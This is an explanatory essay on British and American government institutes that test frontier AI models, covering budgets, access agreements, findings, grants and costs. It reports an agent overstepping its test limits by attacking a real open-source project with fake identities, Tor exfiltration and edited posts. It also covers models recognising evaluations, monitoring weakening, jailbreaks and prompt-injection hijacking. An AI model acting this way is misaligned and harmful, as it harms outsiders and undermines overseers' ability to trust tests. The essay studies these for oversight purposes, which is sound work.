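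Even with a generous levy, the government would still need permanent experts who could read an evaluator's raw results, ask for missing information and order more tests. The 24 FAA engineers overseeing Boeing couldn't question software that nobody had properly explained to them. A law requiring developers to disclose major changes would cost the government little and make every examiner more useful.

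## Government institutes that test AI models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) employ the kind of experts the FAA was short of when it oversaw Boeing. They test advanced AI models, often before release, and tell their governments what the models can do. Unlike the FAA, which can refuse to certify an aircraft, neither institute can stop a company from releasing a model.

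### What the money buys

Most of an institute's money probably goes on staff. Suppose AISI had 200 staff who cost an average of £150,000 each, including pensions and office space. They would cost £30 million a year, half its annual budget of £60 million. They are expensive because AI companies want to hire them too.

Testing also uses a lot of computing power. An agent may work on one task for hours, and testers have to repeat the task many times because the results vary. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported that rising computing costs and the pace of new releases were putting pressure on evaluators just as models were becoming harder to measure.

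Some of the money pays for things that other people can use. In 2024 AISI released Inspect, free software for writing and running tests. Each test has a set of tasks, a procedure for getting the model to attempt them and a scoring rule, so another evaluator can run the same test on a different model. METR, the non-profit evaluator, moved its work to Inspect. In June 2026 AISI published more of the software behind its evaluations. Inspect can score any skill, so developers can also use it to make their products more capable, much as aircraft makers used NACA's wind tunnels to make faster planes. AISI also says its grants to outside researchers total over £15 million.

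An institute's most valuable input is early access to models, which it can't buy because developers share unreleased models only voluntarily.

### From access agreement to report

An evaluation starts with an agreement between the institute and the developer. AISI has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, for example, and the American centre signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. The two sides have to settle which version of the model the testers will get, for how long, and what each side will keep secret. Testers often ask for a version without the usual safeguards. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, they learn that the safeguards worked but not whether the model could have carried out the attack.

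The testers then choose or build the tasks. To test hacking skills, AISI uses "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an agent has to find something like a protected file. In July 2026, it ran seven models a total of 122 times across a new range and an existing one to compare the two, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Afterwards staff read the transcripts, using software to help them search, because a model may have succeeded through a trick that avoided the task or failed because of a badly written instruction.

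Finally, the institute sends its findings to the developer and to officials, ideally early enough for the developer to fix problems before release. The public may hear about them later, or not at all. AISI acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had shared its results mainly with governments and AI companies in its first two years.

AISI can't compel developers to give it access. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give AISI binding regulatory functions. The minister replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

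AISI can still test the public version after release, although by then the public is already exposed to any danger. It can also warn ministers or publish its findings. It has the same options when a developer ignores its findings. These options may influence a company that cares about its reputation or wants government contracts, but a company that cares about neither can carry on as before.

### What developers changed after the tests

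*The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* reported that AISI had evaluated 16 models, and the total passed 30 by the end of the second year. These figures measure how much testing AISI did. Changes to safeguards are better evidence of the testing's effect, and OpenAI and Anthropic each described some in September 2025.

The American centre tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Its staff found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them with an attack that tricks the agent into following someone else's instructions. This method could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, and OpenAI responded by changing its product settings and retraining some of its filters.

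Anthropic gave both institutes access to its safeguards before and after release. One attack they found was a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer many kinds of harmful requests. In response, Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of just blocking that method.

Both companies chose which cases to describe, so the public doesn't know how many findings they rejected. But they had already tested these safeguards themselves and missed the flaws, so the institutes' work added to what the companies had done.

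AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, states that AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. For biological misuse, though, its experts needed about 10 minutes to find one in one model and more than 7 hours in another released six months later. Models' average success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from around 10 percent in early 2024 to around 50 percent in 2025.

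Both safety and capability therefore improved, but hours of jailbreaking and success rates are too different to compare, so they can't show which improved faster. Needing seven hours to jailbreak a model would deter a curious teenager more than it would deter a government's weapons programme. The developers built the better safeguards, with AISI's help on some of them, so AISI can take only part of the credit.

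### A cyber test that reached real people

The July 2026 test went wrong when an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and developers had let AISI switch off the filters that normally block hacking. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

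The agent had researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and some later agents found and reused its accounts. The maintainer refused the code. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm.

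AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Seventeen came from 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21 percent), and the other two came from 1 of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With so few runs, the underlying share of Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions could easily be anywhere from 11 to 35 percent, and it is even less certain because the agents influenced one another.

AISI was partly to blame. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task, though other agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to keep away from outsiders. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and it admitted it hadn't revisited its decision on internet access quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic said the incident showed the need for a wider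 discussion of how to test capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

An institute that tests dangerous abilities can create some of the danger itself, because a realistic test needs an agent with few restrictions, which is also the kind most likely to do damage outside the test. AISI had a much larger budget than its American counterpart, but an unsuspecting volunteer on a software project still had to catch the malicious code. Companies' tests carry the same risk. Earlier that month, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during OpenAI's safety testing.

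AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months. Before resuming most of them, it restricted internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Several of its teams worked on this, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. They could have spent that time testing models, so the staff time an evaluation requires includes the work of making it safe to run.

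#### What the October investigation added

In August AISI couldn't tell whether the agent had understood that its targets were real. In October it published a follow-up in which researchers replayed the scenario. Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Yet when the researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often said it would be harmful. In its own assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

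This result is useful for test designers because it suggests that a model's answers about its values are a poor guide to what it will do in the middle of a task. It doesn't fully settle what the model believed, since the model may have treated the statement about a real person as part of the fiction. Newer Claude models attacked less often, which looks like progress, but they also stated more often that they were in a test.

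### When a model recognises a test

In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less while it lasted. An AI model that can tell a test from ordinary use may also behave better during the test, even if nobody programmed it to. Its scores would then overstate how well it normally behaves.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) provides evidence that the problem is growing. In 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

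If a model can recognize tests, testers could greatly underestimate how often it misbehaves. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model misbehaves in 5 percent of real tasks but in only 0.5 percent of tasks that it takes to be tests. If it correctly identifies 96 percent of tests, the testers will measure a rate of about 0.7 percent, roughly a seventh of the true one. Running ten times as many tests would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error. The actual error could be much smaller than in this example, because a model that only suspects it is being tested may behave no differently.

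AISI's broader concern is monitoring. Companies commonly use one AI model to monitor another by checking its actions and the reasoning text it writes while it works. This fails if the reasoning text stops reflecting what the model is doing. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind the December findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make such monitoring possible. Many were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected when it warned about the problem in May.

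Government institutes that test unreleased models from several developers can check whether a problem is spreading across the industry, and probably no one else could. Each developer knows its own models best but has little access to its competitors' unreleased ones. However, as models get better at recognising tests, their good behaviour in an institute's tests becomes weaker evidence of how they will behave in use. Tests of ability are less affected, because a model that completes a difficult hacking task clearly has the skill, whether or not it knows that the network is simulated.

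### How ministers use the results

AISI also advises the government. In a letter dated 29 November 2026, it told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. Although this was "highly uncertain", AISI believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham read out parts of the letter at a parliamentary hearing the next day, and Byrne (2026) published a transcript of the hearing in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. AISI also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

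Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI and called for international agreement on four principles, including independent checks on developers. He also offered AISI's help to companies that want an independent evaluation, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). So the advice reached the person it was meant for and seems to have influenced him, though he had also been talking to the heads of AI companies. It hasn't yet led to a rule that developers must obey.

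Governments can also use AISI's published research to plan. AISI compared the hacking skills of models that anyone can download with those of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. The best downloadable models matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, a narrower gap than the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured through most of 2025. A minister who learns that a closed model can do something dangerous therefore has perhaps half a year before anyone can download a model with the same ability, which no company could switch off.

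#### How independent AISI is

AISI has published findings that embarrassed both Anthropic and itself, which is a good sign. But it is part of DSIT, the ministry that also promotes the British AI industry, and ministers can change its work without passing a law. In February 2025 the technology secretary replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and told the UK Parliament that the institute's work did not focus on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. AI Now (2025) criticised the change, pointing to AISI's partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. Defence work can be valuable, but much of it stays secret, so others learn less from it.

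The government has other dealings with the companies AISI tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised a new state laboratory for biological threats up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). At face value, that is more than three years of AISI's existing budget, although the credits cost the companies less than their list price. The credits don't go to AISI, and nothing suggests that they have influenced its findings, but they give ministers a reason to stay on good terms with both companies.

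### The American centre stops publishing

The American centre began in the same month as AISI, November 2023, and the Trump administration removed "Safety" from its name in June 2025. Its leadership has changed more than its mission. One director lost the job in April 2026, within days of getting it, and a later director resigned that July.

Earlier reports from the centre were useful, though selective. In September 2025, for instance, it found that agents built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work than agents built on leading American models. The finding helped buyers and also suited a government that wanted them to choose American products.

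The reports then stopped, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why, according to ABC News. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money.

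There is a case for the second view. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger American centre whose director would be the president's principal adviser on AI risks. But it would put that role in law and require annual reports to Congress and outside reviews of the centre's work. AISI also has a direct line to the prime minister, and the public could read its November letter within a day. An informal arrangement without published reports has none of these checks, and outsiders can't tell whether a finding was changed before it reached the president.

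A lack of money doesn't explain why the centre stopped publishing reports, because it published them on a budget of about $10 million before 2026. Staff departures may explain part of it. If political pressure explains the rest, doubling the budget wouldn't make the centre resume publishing. Requiring it to publish its results within, say, 90 days, except for details that would help an attacker, would cost almost nothing and might achieve more.

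The bill that the House Science Committee unanimously advanced in June would establish the centre in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. That would make the centre harder to abolish, but it wouldn't by itself stop a president from replacing the director or holding back a report.

#### The work that continues

The centre still works with companies. In October 2026 Scale AI, which builds tests and training data for AI developers, released DualChem, a chemistry test developed with the centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the test has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly, while the best model answered about 67 percent correctly. Models usually answered even when they identified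 a question as potentially dangerous.

The centre and Scale work under a cooperative research and development agreement, which lets a federal laboratory contribute staff and equipment but not cash. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale built much of the test. The questions are private, so developers can't train their models on them. This is an efficient way for a centre with so little money to get a test.

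But Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025, and Scale hopes to build similar tests for the rest of the government. A public body that relies on such a partner needs enough expertise to check the questions and scoring itself. The public also heard about the results from the company rather than the centre, which is awkward.

### Grants for safety research

Testing can show that a safeguard fails, but it doesn't produce a better one, so AISI also funds outside researchers. One scheme, the £5 million Challenge Fund, offers up to £200,000 per project for work on problems such as preventing misuse, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

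The larger Alignment Project, which AISI launched in July 2025, supports research on keeping AI systems under control and acting as their developers intend. It began with £15 million from governments, charities and companies. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had chosen 60 projects in eight countries. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and some recipients also get computing time.

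Most of the projects are too recent to judge, but the grants have a good chance of funding new work because the project seeks out people in fields like game theory and complexity theory who might otherwise never study AI safety. OpenAI said its money would support projects that AISI had vetted, which keeps the company out of the selection. Still, OpenAI can present a small contribution as evidence that it takes safety seriously, and it might have spent the same sum on similar research anyway.

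Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million for a larger and riskier project, Safeguarded AI, which aims to give mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. If an AI system proposed a plan for balancing a power grid, for example, a separate program called the "gatekeeper" would check the plan against a mathematical model of the grid. It would accept the plan only with a proof that, say, the frequency would stay within safe limits. The guarantee would be only as good as the model of the grid, and nobody has a model nearly good enough to give a similar guarantee that a chatbot won't manipulate its user.

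Much of the money has gone to university mathematicians and computer scientists, who have produced theory and early software but no gatekeeper in regular use. ARIA had also planned to give £18 million to one new organisation to develop the machine-learning part, but dropped that plan in late 2025 as commercial models improved. This was a good decision if companies were going to develop the capability anyway, and few funders stop a programme for that reason.

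American grants have been smaller or more scattered. In 2023 the NSF and the charity Open Philanthropy put $10.9 million into a first round of university research on safe AI systems. DARPA ran a programme called GARD on defending AI systems against deliberately misleading inputs, such as a sticker that makes a vision system misread a road sign. It funded IBM and several universities, among others, and produced free software for testing such defences. None of these programmes has a comparison with rejected applicants, so the share of work that would not have happened without the grants is a guess, but it is probably high, as with the British vehicle grants to universities.

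### Does free testing subsidise the leading developers?

Critics can fairly say that free government testing benefits rich companies in two ways. The institutes find security flaws that the companies would otherwise pay someone to look for, and the companies can tell customers that government experts have examined the model. OpenAI, which had given both institutes access to its models, asked policymakers in 2026 to give the American centre more money and support.

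The first benefit is small. If ten people paid £150,000 a year spend four weeks on a model and use £200,000 of computing, the evaluation costs about £315,000. At AISI's early average of roughly 15 models a year, the total comes to £4.7 million, or 8 percent of its budget. A leading developer's share would be too small to affect its finances, so charging a fee would be fairer to taxpayers but wouldn't change much else. A company might also cut its own testing because AISI does some of it free, and nobody outside the companies can tell whether that has happened.

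A public endorsement could be worth more, particularly to a company selling to banks or hospitals. AISI has written that its evaluations don't aim to designate any system as safe, but a customer who reads that "AISI tested this model" may assume that it passed. The benefit also favours established firms, because AISI can examine only a few models in depth and chooses those of the leading developers. A start-up with a careful product can't tell customers that AISI tested it. AISI could require companies that mention its tests to state how long the testers had, what they looked for and what they found.

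OpenAI may have another reason to support more funding. According to Roll Call, Jay Obernolte, the congressman behind the House bill, is also drafting a broader law that would combine a permanent testing centre with limits on many state AI laws. A company might accept more federal testing in exchange for fewer state rules. Those limits would be worth far more to it than free security work, and their value wouldn't appear in the testing budget.

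These benefits have to be weighed against a good deal of work that no company would have done. Anthropic had little reason to pay for a study showing that its model attacked strangers, but AISI published one. No developer could have measured jailbreaks across all its competitors' systems. Even a two-person start-up can use Inspect for free. Companies do brief ministers, but they have an interest in the outcome.

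The charge is strongest when an institute tests privately, reports the flaws to the developer and publishes nothing, because then the developer gets most of the benefit. AISI came close to that in its first two years but has since moved away from it, while the American centre has moved towards it. Developers can also limit what outsiders publish. At the November hearing Byrne, a Labour MP, complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Settling publication rights in the access agreement before testing begins would prevent some of these disputes.

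### What a full-size institute would cost

FAS estimated that its enlarged American centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Setup and the first five years of operation would therefore cost between $490 million and just over $1 billion. The plan includes 80 to 150 technical staff, so the annual running cost is about $0.8 million to $1 million per technical employee, including computing and support staff.

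AISI is already about this size, with a budget of £60 million (around $80 million) a year. The Treasury confirmed the extra £120 million in October 2026 but did not say what period it covers. If AISI spends it evenly over the three years from April 2027, its budget will rise to £100 million (about $133 million) a year, near the top of the FAS range.

The set-up money would mainly buy security. Some tests need a model's weights, and anyone who steals them can run the model without safeguards. FAS proposes a computing centre with no connection to outside networks, built to withstand attacks by the most capable foreign governments. Existing data centres and AI laboratories don't meet that standard, according to research it cites. The chips would be a minor expense. FAS cites an estimate that 128 to 512 would be enough, and renting 512 at the £2 an hour assumed earlier would cost about £9 million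 a year.

An institute with its own secure computers could examine a model's internal workings and keep its tests private, whereas a developer can watch tests that run on its own servers. The institute could also combine a model with secret data, for example on nuclear weapons. The annual budget would pay for more evaluators, research on controlling AI systems, and a team that could assess an emergency for the president at short notice.

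These are plausible things to want, but the estimate gives little idea of how much each extra million would reduce the danger. Obernolte proposed raising the sum in his bill from $20 million to $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment and acknowledged that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, and a bigger budget would do little good if that cap stayed low.

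Access to model weights could limit testing more than funding does. A secure facility would go unused if no developer agreed to bring its weights there, and FAS only recommends studying whether the government needs new legal powers to require it. FAS also suggests starting with the Department of Energy's existing secure computers. This makes sense because a few tests there would show whether developers will hand over their weights before the government spends $155 million on a new facility.
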